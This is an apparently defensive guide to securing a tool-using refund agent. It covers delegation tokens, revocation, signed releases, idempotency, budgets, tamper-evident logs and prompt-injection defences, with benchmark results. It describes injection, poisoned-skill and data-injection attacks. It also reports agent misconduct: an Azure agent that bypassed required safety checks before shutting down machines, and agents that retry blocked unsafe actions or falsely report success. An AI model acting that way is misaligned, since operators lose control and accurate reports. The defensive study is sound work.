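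### Passing on less authority

The shop might add a second agent that checks delivery records for the refund agent. If the refund agent gives it a copy of its own token, the delivery agent can request refunds too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes another problem, in which the second agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the runtime but not the user. The refund service would then have no reliable customer identity to compare with the order.

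A macaroon, a type of token that predates AI agents, lets its holder add restrictions but not remove them. The issuer uses a secret key *k* to compute a signature *s₀ = H(k, identifier)*, where *H* is a keyed hash function that is impractical to reverse. To add a restriction *c₁*, the refund agent's runtime computes *s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)*. It passes the identifier, *c₁* and *s₁* to the delivery agent, but not *s₀*. The delivery agent can add another restriction in the same way, but removing the first would require recovering *s₀* from *s₁*. The issuer has *k*, so it can recompute the chain of signatures and check every restriction.

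The refund agent could therefore limit its token to reading this order for two minutes, without contacting the issuer. These restrictions help only if the service that receives the token can check them. It could not check a restriction such as "only for helping with the kettle".

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent's whole task. When an agent delegates work, the new grant may not broaden the purpose, the types of data, the permitted operations or the destinations, and it must allow fewer further delegations than the grant it came from. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts creates a formatting agent, which may reply only to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address to the formatting agent's destinations, the system refuses before the formatting agent receives any work.

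*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that authority cannot grow along such a chain. Each grant after the first can only remove permissions or add conditions, so no grant is broader than the first. The proof holds only if an enforcement point verifies every step. The paper cites a technical report on a system called cA2A, which tested 5,400 generated chains and needed about 0.22 milliseconds per step. A model's response takes at least a thousand times as long, so verification need not add much delay.

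The theorem doesn't protect against an initial grant that was too broad. If the refund agent's own rule allows five refunds on one coffee machine, the agent can legitimately pass that permission on.

### Taking authority back

Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, since an unwanted credential soon expires. Waiting for expiry would be too slow for a refund agent, because a hijacked agent issuing 20 refunds of €50 a minute would reach the €1,000 review threshold in one minute. The refund service should therefore check for revocation on every call.

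Revocation also has to reach agents further down the chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where someone shuts down a supervisor agent, but the agents it launched keep running unnoticed. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the verifier works back from the token in use to the original grant. At every step, it checks the signature, whether the token grants no more than the one before it, and whether it has been revoked. The verifier never relies on stored results from earlier checks, so once the shop revokes the refund agent's token, the delivery agent's next call fails too.

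Authorisation gets more complicated if the delivery agent also works for the returns department. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that keeps such a shared agent's access as long as one independent chain of authority remains valid. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent holds from the part it may currently use, so a problem in one agent can lead to restrictions on the others before anyone revokes a credential. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) uses a current graph of who has delegated what to whom instead of fixed tokens. Changes to the graph affect the next decision, but every decision depends on the graph being available and correct. None of these designs can recover data that an agent has already read or a refund that the shop has already paid.

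Existing standards cover only part of this. OAuth's token exchange can record a chain of programs acting for one another, but *Bounded Agents* points out that recording the chain does not narrow the permissions passed along it. The standard also has no rules about combinations of permitted actions or about what an agent has already done. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) acknowledges that MCP's authorisation assumes a person approving access in a browser, and lists agent identity and narrower delegation to sub-agents as work still to do. An operator can get signed tokens, expiry dates and scopes off the shelf, but delegation across several agents still needs a custom control.

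### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. A year in production led Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal to redesign it, as they described in August 2026 in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.*

In one incident, an agent was instructed to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent found a past safe shutdown in its memory and went ahead. It had permission to shut down the machine, and the approval policy did not cover the path it used. A rule enforced outside the model, requiring five recent, successful checks on every path, would have prevented the shutdown.

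Like OpenShell, the redesigned system keeps real credentials outside the sandbox and adds them to requests there. Tools inside the sandbox hold only temporary handles. Each handle works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use, which is far narrower than a typical OAuth scope.

Because a whole team shares the agent, a junior employee might use it to do something that only an administrator may do. Security engineers call a program that someone can misuse this way a confused deputy. Microsoft's solution is to set the available tools, memory and credentials according to the caller's role before the model starts work. The agent can never exceed the caller's authority, which the environment can restrict further.

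The agent can currently read without approval, but it needs a person's consent for every change and cannot delete anything. Microsoft is building a separate guard that would check the operation, its target and the evidence for it, then let low-risk changes through. Mehta and Agarwal call this guard the least settled part of the design. Their article is good evidence of what went wrong, but it's weak evidence of how much the redesign helped because it gives no measurements.

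They do report recently closing two gaps. An action blocked in one tool was still possible through another execution channel, and an MCP server could expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it. The product's documentation describes other behaviour an assessor should check. An administrator can attach custom checks called hooks, and a hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global deny, although Microsoft logs every override. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, a hook on the main agent can control whether that agent launches a child agent, but the system does not copy the hook into the child's own loop. Child agents also share the main agent's identity, as msandbu (2026) notes in *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories*.

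None of this shows that a sub-agent can exceed the caller's authority, since the handles may still limit each call. But an investigator can't tell from identity alone which agent acted, and an administrator could easily assume that a hook on the main agent also covers its sub-agents. The shop can test for the same kind of gap by sending the second customer's €45 request through every route to the refund service, including the delivery agent, and checking that the service refuses it each time.

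## Use standard release, workflow and rate controls

The refund service refuses to refund somebody else's order only as long as it runs the rule the shop wrote. Anyone who can edit that rule, or the code and prompt around it, doesn't need to trick the agent, so the shop has to control what goes into production. It also needs a refund process that survives a crash without paying twice, a limit on the total loss, and a log that an intruder can't rewrite unnoticed. Software companies had working methods for all of these long before agents, and most also apply to agents.

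### A gate for code, prompts and policies

A build turns source code into the file that runs. Provenance is verifiable evidence of where such a file came from and how someone produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification for provenance, and SLSA's *Build* defines three levels of assurance:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes, but forging it is trivial |
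| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from them | Tampering during the build |

Two other projects, in-toto and Sigstore, often supply the parts. The in-toto framework supports verifiable statements about each step, such as a build or a test, and Sigstore provides signatures and a public record of those signatures.

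A signature helps only if something checks it before the software starts. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a gate that does this in Borg, the system that runs Google's services. When an employee submits a program, the gate checks it against the policy for that service. The program receives the certificate it needs to talk to other services only if it passes. By default, Google must be able to trace the program to its source code, and both code and configuration must go through the normal review process. A second process rechecks running programs at least once a day. Staff can bypass the gate in an emergency, but they have to give a reason, and the central security team is notified. Google Cloud reports that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week, so a gate can work at scale.

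Including configuration, as Google does, is especially useful for agents because a changed prompt can alter an agent's behaviour as much as changed code can. Graventure would sign prompt templates, policies, workflow definitions and tool adapters, the small programs that turn a tool call into a request to a service. The shop could list the digest of every such file in a signed manifest and have its gate reject any release that doesn't match. If someone changed €50 to €500 in the refund rule after signing, the gate would reject the release.

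The signature check is an established control, but the shop has to decide what belongs in the manifest and block other routes into production. If the runtime loads its prompt from a database that the marketing team can edit, the check covers a copy of the prompt that the agent doesn't use. There is little evidence on how well operators do this for agents. Chen and colleagues found that the research they reviewed was weak on deployment controls and operational governance.

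### Malicious software with valid signatures

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name TanStack, a family of programming libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains why the packages had valid provenance. The attackers proposed a code change, and a misconfigured workflow ran their code inside the trusted project. The code put files in a cache that the release workflow later loaded. Code in those files read a token from the release workflow's memory and used it to publish and sign the packages.

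The provenance correctly named the project, workflow and build platform, so a check of those names would have passed. The platform met level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. A level 3 platform would have prevented the cache poisoning.

Level 3 doesn't help if the malicious code is already in the source. On 1 June, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's account to push unreviewed changes and let the normal pipeline build them. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 affected packages, again with valid provenance. SLSA's newer Source Track records whether a change went through review, and a gate could require that record too.

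Agents add a kind of package called a skill, a folder containing a text file of instructions for the agent and often some scripts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that the scripts run with the agent's existing access to files, the network and credentials. It cites a study that ran skills in a test environment and confirmed 157 as malicious. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites another study that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. It also notes that ClawHub, a large public registry, scans skills after publication, so early users may install a skill before it is scanned.

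A signature on a skill or tool shows who published it and that the file hasn't changed since, but not what the code does. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a signed tool that sends scanned documents to a text-recognition service. The tool kept a salary sheet from one call and hid it in a later request to the same service, which had permission to see invoices but not salaries. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits where tools can send data, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial. It always missed the hidden salary sheet, because the text-recognition service was on its list of allowed destinations.

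Their remedy is to run each call in fresh copies of the tool, each with only the data its destination is allowed to receive. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs. The designers tested this prototype themselves, but the shop can apply the idea with little effort. For example, a parcel-tracking tool can start afresh for each call and receive a parcel number without the customer's name or complaint.

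### Remote tools that change after approval

The shop can compute the digest of a skill on its own disk and refuse any other version. It can't do this for a tool on somebody else's server, because it never receives the code that runs there.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public registry for the Model Context Protocol. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination without changing their identifiers. There were 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions.

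*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, recommends signing tool definitions, storing their digests and requiring new approval when they change. These established controls detect changes to a tool's definition, but not changes to its behaviour when the definition stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools changed their responses without changing their version numbers.

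Such tests can run before an agent uses a tool. In one experiment with deliberately altered tools, they reduced the number of tasks with corrupted inputs from 15 of 16 to 9. But a tool can pass every test and still copy data elsewhere. No known method can guarantee from outside that a remote tool still behaves as it did when it was approved, so this control is unsolved. Where possible, the shop should run its own copy of a version it has reviewed.

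### A refund whose confirmation is lost

A durable workflow saves the result of each step to permanent storage before starting the next, so after a crash it can continue from the last saved step. Recovery is harder when a crash or timeout happens during a step that changes another company's system.

Suppose the refund service sends the payment provider a request to return €38 for the kettle. The provider pays, but the network loses the confirmation. If the service tries again, the customer may receive €76, but if it gives up, it has no record of whether the customer received anything.

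The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request:

1. The refund service creates a record for this refund with the key `kettle-refund-1`. In the same database transaction, it reserves €38 of the day's budget.
2. It sends the amount and the key to the provider.
3. The provider pays €38 and saves the key with the payment.
4. The confirmation never arrives, so the service marks the outcome as unknown.
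5. The service sends the same request again with the same key.
6. The provider finds the key, pays nothing and returns the original confirmation.
7. The service marks the refund as complete, and the agent can tell the customer.

The provider must save the key in the same transaction as the payment, as *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) emphasises. Otherwise, a crash between the two writes could leave a payment without a key, and the next attempt would pay again. None of this is specific to agents, and *Building on Quicksand* (2009) already discussed how transactions make repeated operations safe.

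An operator can still get the key wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's name, the action, its contents and a time period. A retry that falls into the next period therefore gets a new key and can pay twice. Using one key for each refund record avoids this. Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) describes a draft internet standard that lets each provider decide how long to keep them. The draft forbids clients from relying on a key after that period but provides no method for checking that their retries fit within it. If the provider deletes keys after 24 hours and the shop's queue retries after 30 hours, the customer gets €76. The shop's last retry must therefore come well before the key expires.

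### Why checking first is not enough

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested whether a capable model can avoid double payments by checking the account before it tries again. The study used nine models and six simulated services over 25,930 runs, and compared the agent's actions in each run with a hidden record of what had happened.

When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was delayed and took effect later, they repeated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, 74% of runs ended with a duplicate, since the agent saw no error and had no reason to check. These duplicates were of actions such as sending emails and opening support tickets, not refunds, because the simulated refund function was already safe to repeat.

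Li also proves that checking cannot solve the delayed case in general. When two requests time out, one may be lost while the other takes effect an hour later. Until then, every check gives the same answer for both. An agent that reliably finishes the task must resend the lost request, so it will also resend the delayed one and cause a duplicate. Waiting works only if someone knows the longest possible delay. With delays of up to two hours, waiting one hour got the right result in 84% of runs and took about 50 minutes on average. Keys attached by software did so in 94% of runs and took 1.5 minutes.

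When every action accepted a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, even though the models had to attach the keys themselves. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key on the first attempt or changed the key on the second. The refund service should therefore create the key itself rather than ever let the model choose it.

A key prevents the second payment, but the shop still has to find out what happened to the first. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, repeatedly crashed an agent runtime on one machine. In 200 tests of crashes and repeated requests, the full system caused no repeated actions, while each of three simpler systems caused 117. With the recovery check switched off, there were still no duplicates, but all 100 crashes that came after an action left that action's outcome unresolved. The full system had about one-seventh of the simplest system's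 throughput. The slowdown matters little for the shop, which receives about seven messages a minute.

Incoming messages can repeat too. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a real agent service that had started work on a request when its proxy returned an error. The sender tried again eight seconds later. The developers added a cache that recognises identical requests for 30 seconds. If the shop's agent handled one complaint twice, each run could create its own refund record and key, and the provider would treat them as separate refunds. The €50 limit per order would stop a second €38 refund, but not a second €20 refund. The shop should allow only one open refund record per complaint.

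Some failures need a compensating action, a new step that offsets an earlier one. If the provider rejects the refund, the workflow releases the €38 it reserved and passes the case to staff. It must not do this after a timeout, because the provider may already have paid the refund. Other steps can't be fully offset. The shop can send a correction after a wrong email, but the customer will still have seen the first one.

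Saved steps and provider-side keys are established controls, but connecting them so that every route to a refund uses the right key is custom work. If a provider accepts no keys and gives no limit on delays, the shop can't guarantee by itself that each refund is paid only once, so a person should settle unclear cases with the provider.

### What a budget stops

Suppose an attacker finds a way to make the agent issue wrong refunds that pass every rule. At €50 each and 20 a minute, the shop loses €1,000 a minute, or €30,000 in half an hour, even though the rate limit works correctly.

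| Time since the attack began | Loss with the rate limit alone | Loss if staff reject everything after €1,000 | Loss if staff approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 2 minutes | €2,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 |
| 30 minutes | €30,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 |

The last column assumes that staff approve refunds as fast as they arrive. Even then, the hard budget limits the loss to €2,000. Reservations have to count towards the budget, or refunds with unknown outcomes could take the shop over it.

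If the budget resets at midnight, an attacker who starts at 23:58 could take €2,000 before the reset and another €2,000 by 00:02. Limiting the total over the previous 24 hours prevents this. An attacker can also use up the €2,000 so that honest customers have to wait. The shop needs a staffed process for those customers that the agent can't use.

A circuit breaker switches off a function after a set number of failures or warning signs. The shop might stop automatic refunds in a conversation after three requests for other people's orders, and stop them everywhere if the payment provider keeps timing out. Graventure suggests automatically reducing the permissions of an agent that repeatedly trips breakers. Someone could trip a shop-wide breaker on purpose, so it is better to cut off only the one conversation first when the cause allows it.

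Money limits don't prevent harms that cost no money at the time. The agent could send a customer's address to a violent former partner, promise a replacement that the shop doesn't owe, or wrongly reject hundreds of honest claims, all while the refund total stays at €0. The shop can make a mass leak harder by limiting how many orders the agent reads in a conversation and how many messages it sends. But an attacker may want just one address, and only the access rules from the previous steps can protect it.

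Rate limiting is a standard feature of network software and works the same way whether a person or a model makes the request. There is much less evidence on where to set the limits for agents, or on which warning signs should trip a circuit breaker. Graventure lists these controls but reports no tests of them. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) found 660 pairings of an attack with a proposed safeguard in 98 sources, but only 278 had a direct assessment.

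In Li's experiment, agents caused duplicates in only 0.4% of runs when a service clearly refused a request, for example because of a rate limit. The refund service should therefore return a plain refusal when a limit applies and never leave the agent waiting for a timeout.

### Logs that resist alteration

An intruder who can edit the log can hide the refunds. The refund service should therefore keep the log outside the sandbox, where no tool running inside can reach it.

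A hash chain makes later changes to the log detectable. For each entry *eₙ*, the service computes a code *hₙ = H(k, hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*, where *H* is a keyed hash function and *k* its secret key, as in a macaroon, and *hₙ₋₁* is the previous entry's code. If someone changes entry 500, its code no longer matches. If they replace that code, entry 501's code no longer matches, and so on through the log. An intruder with the key could recompute the whole chain, a limit that Xu acknowledges. Deleting the newest entries also goes undetected, because the shorter chain is still valid. The shop can address both problems by regularly sending the latest code to a separate system that the refund service can add to but not edit.

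Secure logging can also interfere with the work it records. Xu's runtime marked an action as finished only after saving evidence of it. When Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 runs stayed unresolved. The shop should write its first log entry before paying a refund, so that a failed write delays the refund instead of leaving it unrecorded.

These methods protect the log but don't determine what goes into it. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open project for recording what software does, and its conventions give common names to the recorded fields. The conventions for generative AI are still changing. Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) lists recent additions, including fields for the Model Context Protocol in version 1.39 and a required tool name for tool calls in version 1.41. In June 2026, the project moved these conventions to a separate repository. They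 remained in "Development" status there, with no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

A renamed field can break an alarm without any error message. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name misses newer records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies that older software should keep its existing names by default, so two products in one shop may use different names. The shop should pin the version it uses and test its alarms after every upgrade. It can put order numbers, amounts and idempotency keys in fields it defines itself.

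A complete and unaltered log may still show nothing wrong. Koch notes that a trace can be authentic and still fail to establish the claim that matters. In a scenario from Chen and colleagues' review of agent security, a developer asks an agent to summarise bug reports. Hidden instructions in one report lead the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them away and delete the project's history. The agent has permission for every step, so the log contains only ordinary tool calls. Under the shop's first rule, the log of the coffee-machine fraud would similarly show five permitted refunds of €48.

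The agent's own report is no substitute, since agents that had caused a duplicate in Li's runs reported success 90% of the time. The shop needs a second record to compare with the log, such as the payment provider's daily statement. Two payments for one refund record reveal a double refund even if the log contains only one success. Comparing events within a log can also help. Both TanStack release runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for failed runs that published packages would have exposed the attack within minutes.

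## Keep untrusted text from steering actions

In the bug-report scenario, the attacker supplied only text, and the agent did the damage with permissions it already had. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection, because the instructions reach the agent through outside content such as a web page or document. In direct prompt injection, they arrive in the user's input. The refund agent faces both, since its users are customers whose messages the shop has no reason to trust.

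### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software had a similar problem. If a web shop pasted a customer's name into a database command, the customer could type a command instead of a name. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. Data execution prevention applies the same idea by stopping processors from running memory marked as data.

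A language model receives its message list as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), with no such mark, and any token can affect the output. A developer can put markers around the complaint and tell the model to ignore commands between them, but the markers are tokens too. Training can make a model ignore those commands more often, but can't guarantee it. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Operating systems avoid this by keeping each program out of the others' memory.

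Even if a perfect boundary kept an attacker from giving an agent new instructions, the attacker could still supply false facts that lead the agent to make a permitted call. Kim and colleagues list this separately as malicious data injection, with a false value for a financial parameter as one example. Attackers adapted in a similar way after data execution prevention became common, by chaining together pieces of code that were already in the program.

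### A planner that never reads the message

The runtime can keep untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the actions and has the tools. The developer Simon Willison proposed doing this by giving the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The runtime stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool by name without seeing their contents.

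CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) builds on this pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planner writes a Python program that fixes which tools run and in what order, while the quarantined model reads the untrusted data. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the pattern formally and concludes that an injection cannot add a tool call, because the planner never receives the injected text.

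This guarantee assumes that the original request is trustworthy. It also rules out some useful work, such as completing today's tasks from a to-do list, because the planner can't write the program without reading the list. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the pattern to agents that operate a screen, treats this as a fundamental limitation.

A planner can also undo its own protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on a task that required reading a file and following its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to select the branch. With CaMeL's other checks switched off, an injection in the file succeeded.

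Even when the plan is sound, the pattern protects the sequence of calls but not the values in them. The quarantined model still reads the attacker's text and can return a wrong account number. A wrong answer can also send a plan down the wrong branch, an attack that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls branch steering. In the CaMeL rerun, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model when the system didn't check where values came from.

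### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's remaining checks use labels. So does FIDES, a system from Microsoft that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe in detail. Every value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. When software combines two values *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and

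readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

A model's output gets the combined labels of everything in its input, since nobody can tell which parts of the input influenced the output. The runtime sets the labels, so text in a message can't change them.

Before each tool call, the runtime checks two policies. A call with consequences may depend only on trusted data, and a call that sends data may send it only to people allowed to read it. In a simple agent, these policies would stop most useful work, because one untrusted message in the context makes every later output untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in variables and lets the quarantined model give the planner answers of a restricted type. A policy can accept a yes-or-no answer, for example, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

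Costa and colleagues assume that the user is trusted, but the shop can't assume this about its customers. It has to supply the trusted task itself and treat the customer's message as untrusted data. Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle through the form on the kettle's order page, and the message contains hidden instructions for the agent to refund somebody else's order and reveal that person's address.

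1. The runtime gives the planner the shop's fixed task, along with the customer's identity and the order number from the login session. All of these are trusted.
2. The planner looks up the order. The database returns a delivered kettle and a price of €38, also trusted.
3. The planner calls the function that reads the message. The runtime stores the untrusted text as `#message` and shows the planner only that name.
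4. The planner has the quarantined model answer whether the customer wants a refund for a damaged item. The hidden text reaches this model, but the model has no tools and can return only yes or no.
5. The planner reads "yes". Its context now contains one untrusted bit, which the shop's policy allows before a refund request.
6. The planner requests €38 for the order in the session. The refund service applies its own rule and pays.
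7. The planner sends a reply to the address in the session. The reply may depend on untrusted text, but its destination may not, and it may contain only data that this customer may read.

The planner never receives the hidden instructions, so the other order and address are never at risk. The attacker can at most turn a "no" into a "yes" and get a refund on their own order, which they could also do by lying.

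Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on, after the researchers had manually discounted three that the benchmark counted. The checks also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

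| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Many banking tasks failed by design, because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Other tasks failed because the model confused variable names, and a better model helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

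The researchers got this zero after labelling as untrusted every field where the benchmark ever placed an attack. Operators don't know in advance where attacks will appear, and a field wrongly labelled as trusted defeats the whole scheme. The test is therefore good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show that operators will label fields correctly.

CaMeL similarly reduces task completion. *ATrust* (2026) reports that in tests with Claude 3.5 Haiku, CaMeL cut the success rate of banking attacks from 19% to zero. Completion of banking tasks without an attack fell only from 63% to 56%, but completion of travel tasks fell from 55% to 5%. In the *LLMbda Calculus* rerun, CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on, but task completion collapsed. The same paper reports that a newer system, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security with no loss of task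 completion, so the tradeoff may not be permanent.

Labels also don't prevent every leak. With FIDES, an observer can still infer secrets from which tools the agent calls. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* adds that refused requests can reveal private data if an attacker sees their arguments, but that showing only the refused tool's name is harmless. The shop should therefore tell the customer that a request failed and keep the details in its own log.

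### When the message sets the amount

The kettle refund was easy because it equals a price in the shop's database. But if a customer bought six glasses for €48 and the shop refunds €8 for each broken one, the refund depends on a number found only in the customer's message.

One glass broke, but the quarantined model returns six. The customer may have lied, or hidden text may have misled the model. Either way, the runtime correctly labels the number as untrusted. If the policy rejects untrusted amounts, the shop can't pay partial refunds automatically, but if it accepts them, the shop pays €48 instead of €8.

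The shop can restrict the answer to a whole number from one to six and have ordinary software multiply it by €8. This prevents a refund larger than the price, but a false answer in that range can still cost the shop €40. Labels can't prevent this loss because they record where a number came from, not whether it is true.

*The LLMbda Calculus* finds the same kind of failure in four independently built systems, including CaMeL and FIDES. The user tells the agent to make a payment described in a document that an attacker has changed. CaMeL's threat model had already excluded this case. The paper calls such cases the semantic limit of information-flow defences, which seems right, since the user has authorised the document to determine the payment.

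*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that use false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% against CaMeL without its policies and 23.1% against CaMeL with them. The policies helped so little partly because the implementation wrongly dropped the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value. Fixing this should lower the 23.1% figure, but an operator could easily miss such a fault and believe the labels were working.

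### Rules on each tool call

Label tracking usually requires rebuilding the agent. Rule languages are easier to add because they need only a check between the model and its tools. The shop's policy engine already checks refunds this way. Progent and AgentSpec extend these checks to every tool and let the rules change with the task.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that blocks any call no rule allows. For the kettle, the relevant rule might be:

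```
ALLOW request_refund when order = kettle_order and amount <= 38
```

A second model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. That model may read injected text, so Progent doesn't trust its proposals. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, which is a program that decides logical questions exactly, checks whether

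*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*.

If it holds, the new policy *P′* allows nothing the old policy didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. In the shop, Progent automatically applies a change that limits refunds to the kettle order, but a change that lets the agent email outsiders needs approval. Only 6% of proposed changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

Progent therefore guarantees that the agent can't gain permissions without approval, but not that the first policy was right or that the approver is careful. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, where the agent completed about as many tasks as before, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. But these tests approved every proposed change automatically, to simulate a careless user. That removes the protection the guarantee depends on, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well a model writes rules.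 When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero.

If the operator refuses all expansions, Progent blocks tasks that turn out to need another tool. It also can't stop an attack that changes only the agent's reply, or one that uses only permissions the task needs, such as a false claim for six broken glasses. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects more broadly that the guarantee depends on complete and correct rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

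*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One example pauses a bank transfer for the user's confirmation if the recipient isn't a family member. The response always runs when the trigger and condition hold, provided the software evaluates both correctly. But a harmful call goes through if nobody wrote a rule for it. In Progent, a missing rule keeps the user's task from being completed, which is usually the better mistake when money is involved.

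An AgentSpec rule can also respond by having a model reconsider its plan, but that makes the check probabilistic rather than fixed. The shop should instead use the responses that stop the action or send it to a person. In tests, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. The tests covered risky code, robots and driving, so they are weak evidence about prompt injection. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules for the robots. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous actions.

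An agent may retry an action after a check blocks it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small open models whose actions had become unsafe because a record had changed. The models retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the record had a new version and were given a possibly outdated copy. They retried after 1.6% of blocks when the refusal included the failed condition and the current value. The check still has to block every unsafe attempt, but a clear refusal reduces the number of attempts.

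### What detectors miss

An operator can also train a model to resist injections or use a separate detector to screen incoming text. Anthropic screens tool results the same way it screens web pages, and notes that a small, fast model can do it. Its engineers prefer to inspect the text before the agent reads it, because the log may show nothing wrong afterwards, as in the bug-report scenario.

Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar attacks than on the data used to develop them. Shi and colleagues tested three detectors, including Meta's LlamaPromptGuard 2, on AgentDojo. All three missed many attacks and flagged many harmless inputs. Models also vary greatly in how well they resist attacks. *ATrust* reports that, without any added defence, attack success on AgentDojo was 8% for Kimi-K2.5, 47% for GPT-4o and 51% for Qwen3-Coder.

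Claude Opus 4.7 did far better in May 2026, with the rates already mentioned of about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% for 100 adaptive ones. Suppose 100 of the shop's 10,000 daily messages are hostile and each is a separate single attempt:

100 × 0.001 = 0.1 successes a day, or about one every ten days.

The 5–6% is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, not the success rate of each attempt. If one attacker sends all 100 messages each day and adapts each to the previous reply, a daily series would succeed about once every 17 to 20 days. These figures apply to one model on one benchmark, so the shop should get current rates for the model it runs and test that model on the kind of messages the shop receives.

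One success every ten days may be tolerable if it means a wrong €38 refund, but not if it exposes another customer's address.

### What false alarms cost

A detector also does harm when it blocks honest customers. With the 0.4% false-alarm rate of Anthropic's command detector, the shop would wrongly block about 40 of its 9,900 honest messages a day, a number staff could handle.

Fixed rules can raise far more false alarms. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general monitoring rules, such as requiring approval before any payment, to recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o. At least one rule fired on 70.1% of successful attacks and on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, where honest users also make payments, the rules fired on 79.2% of harmless runs.

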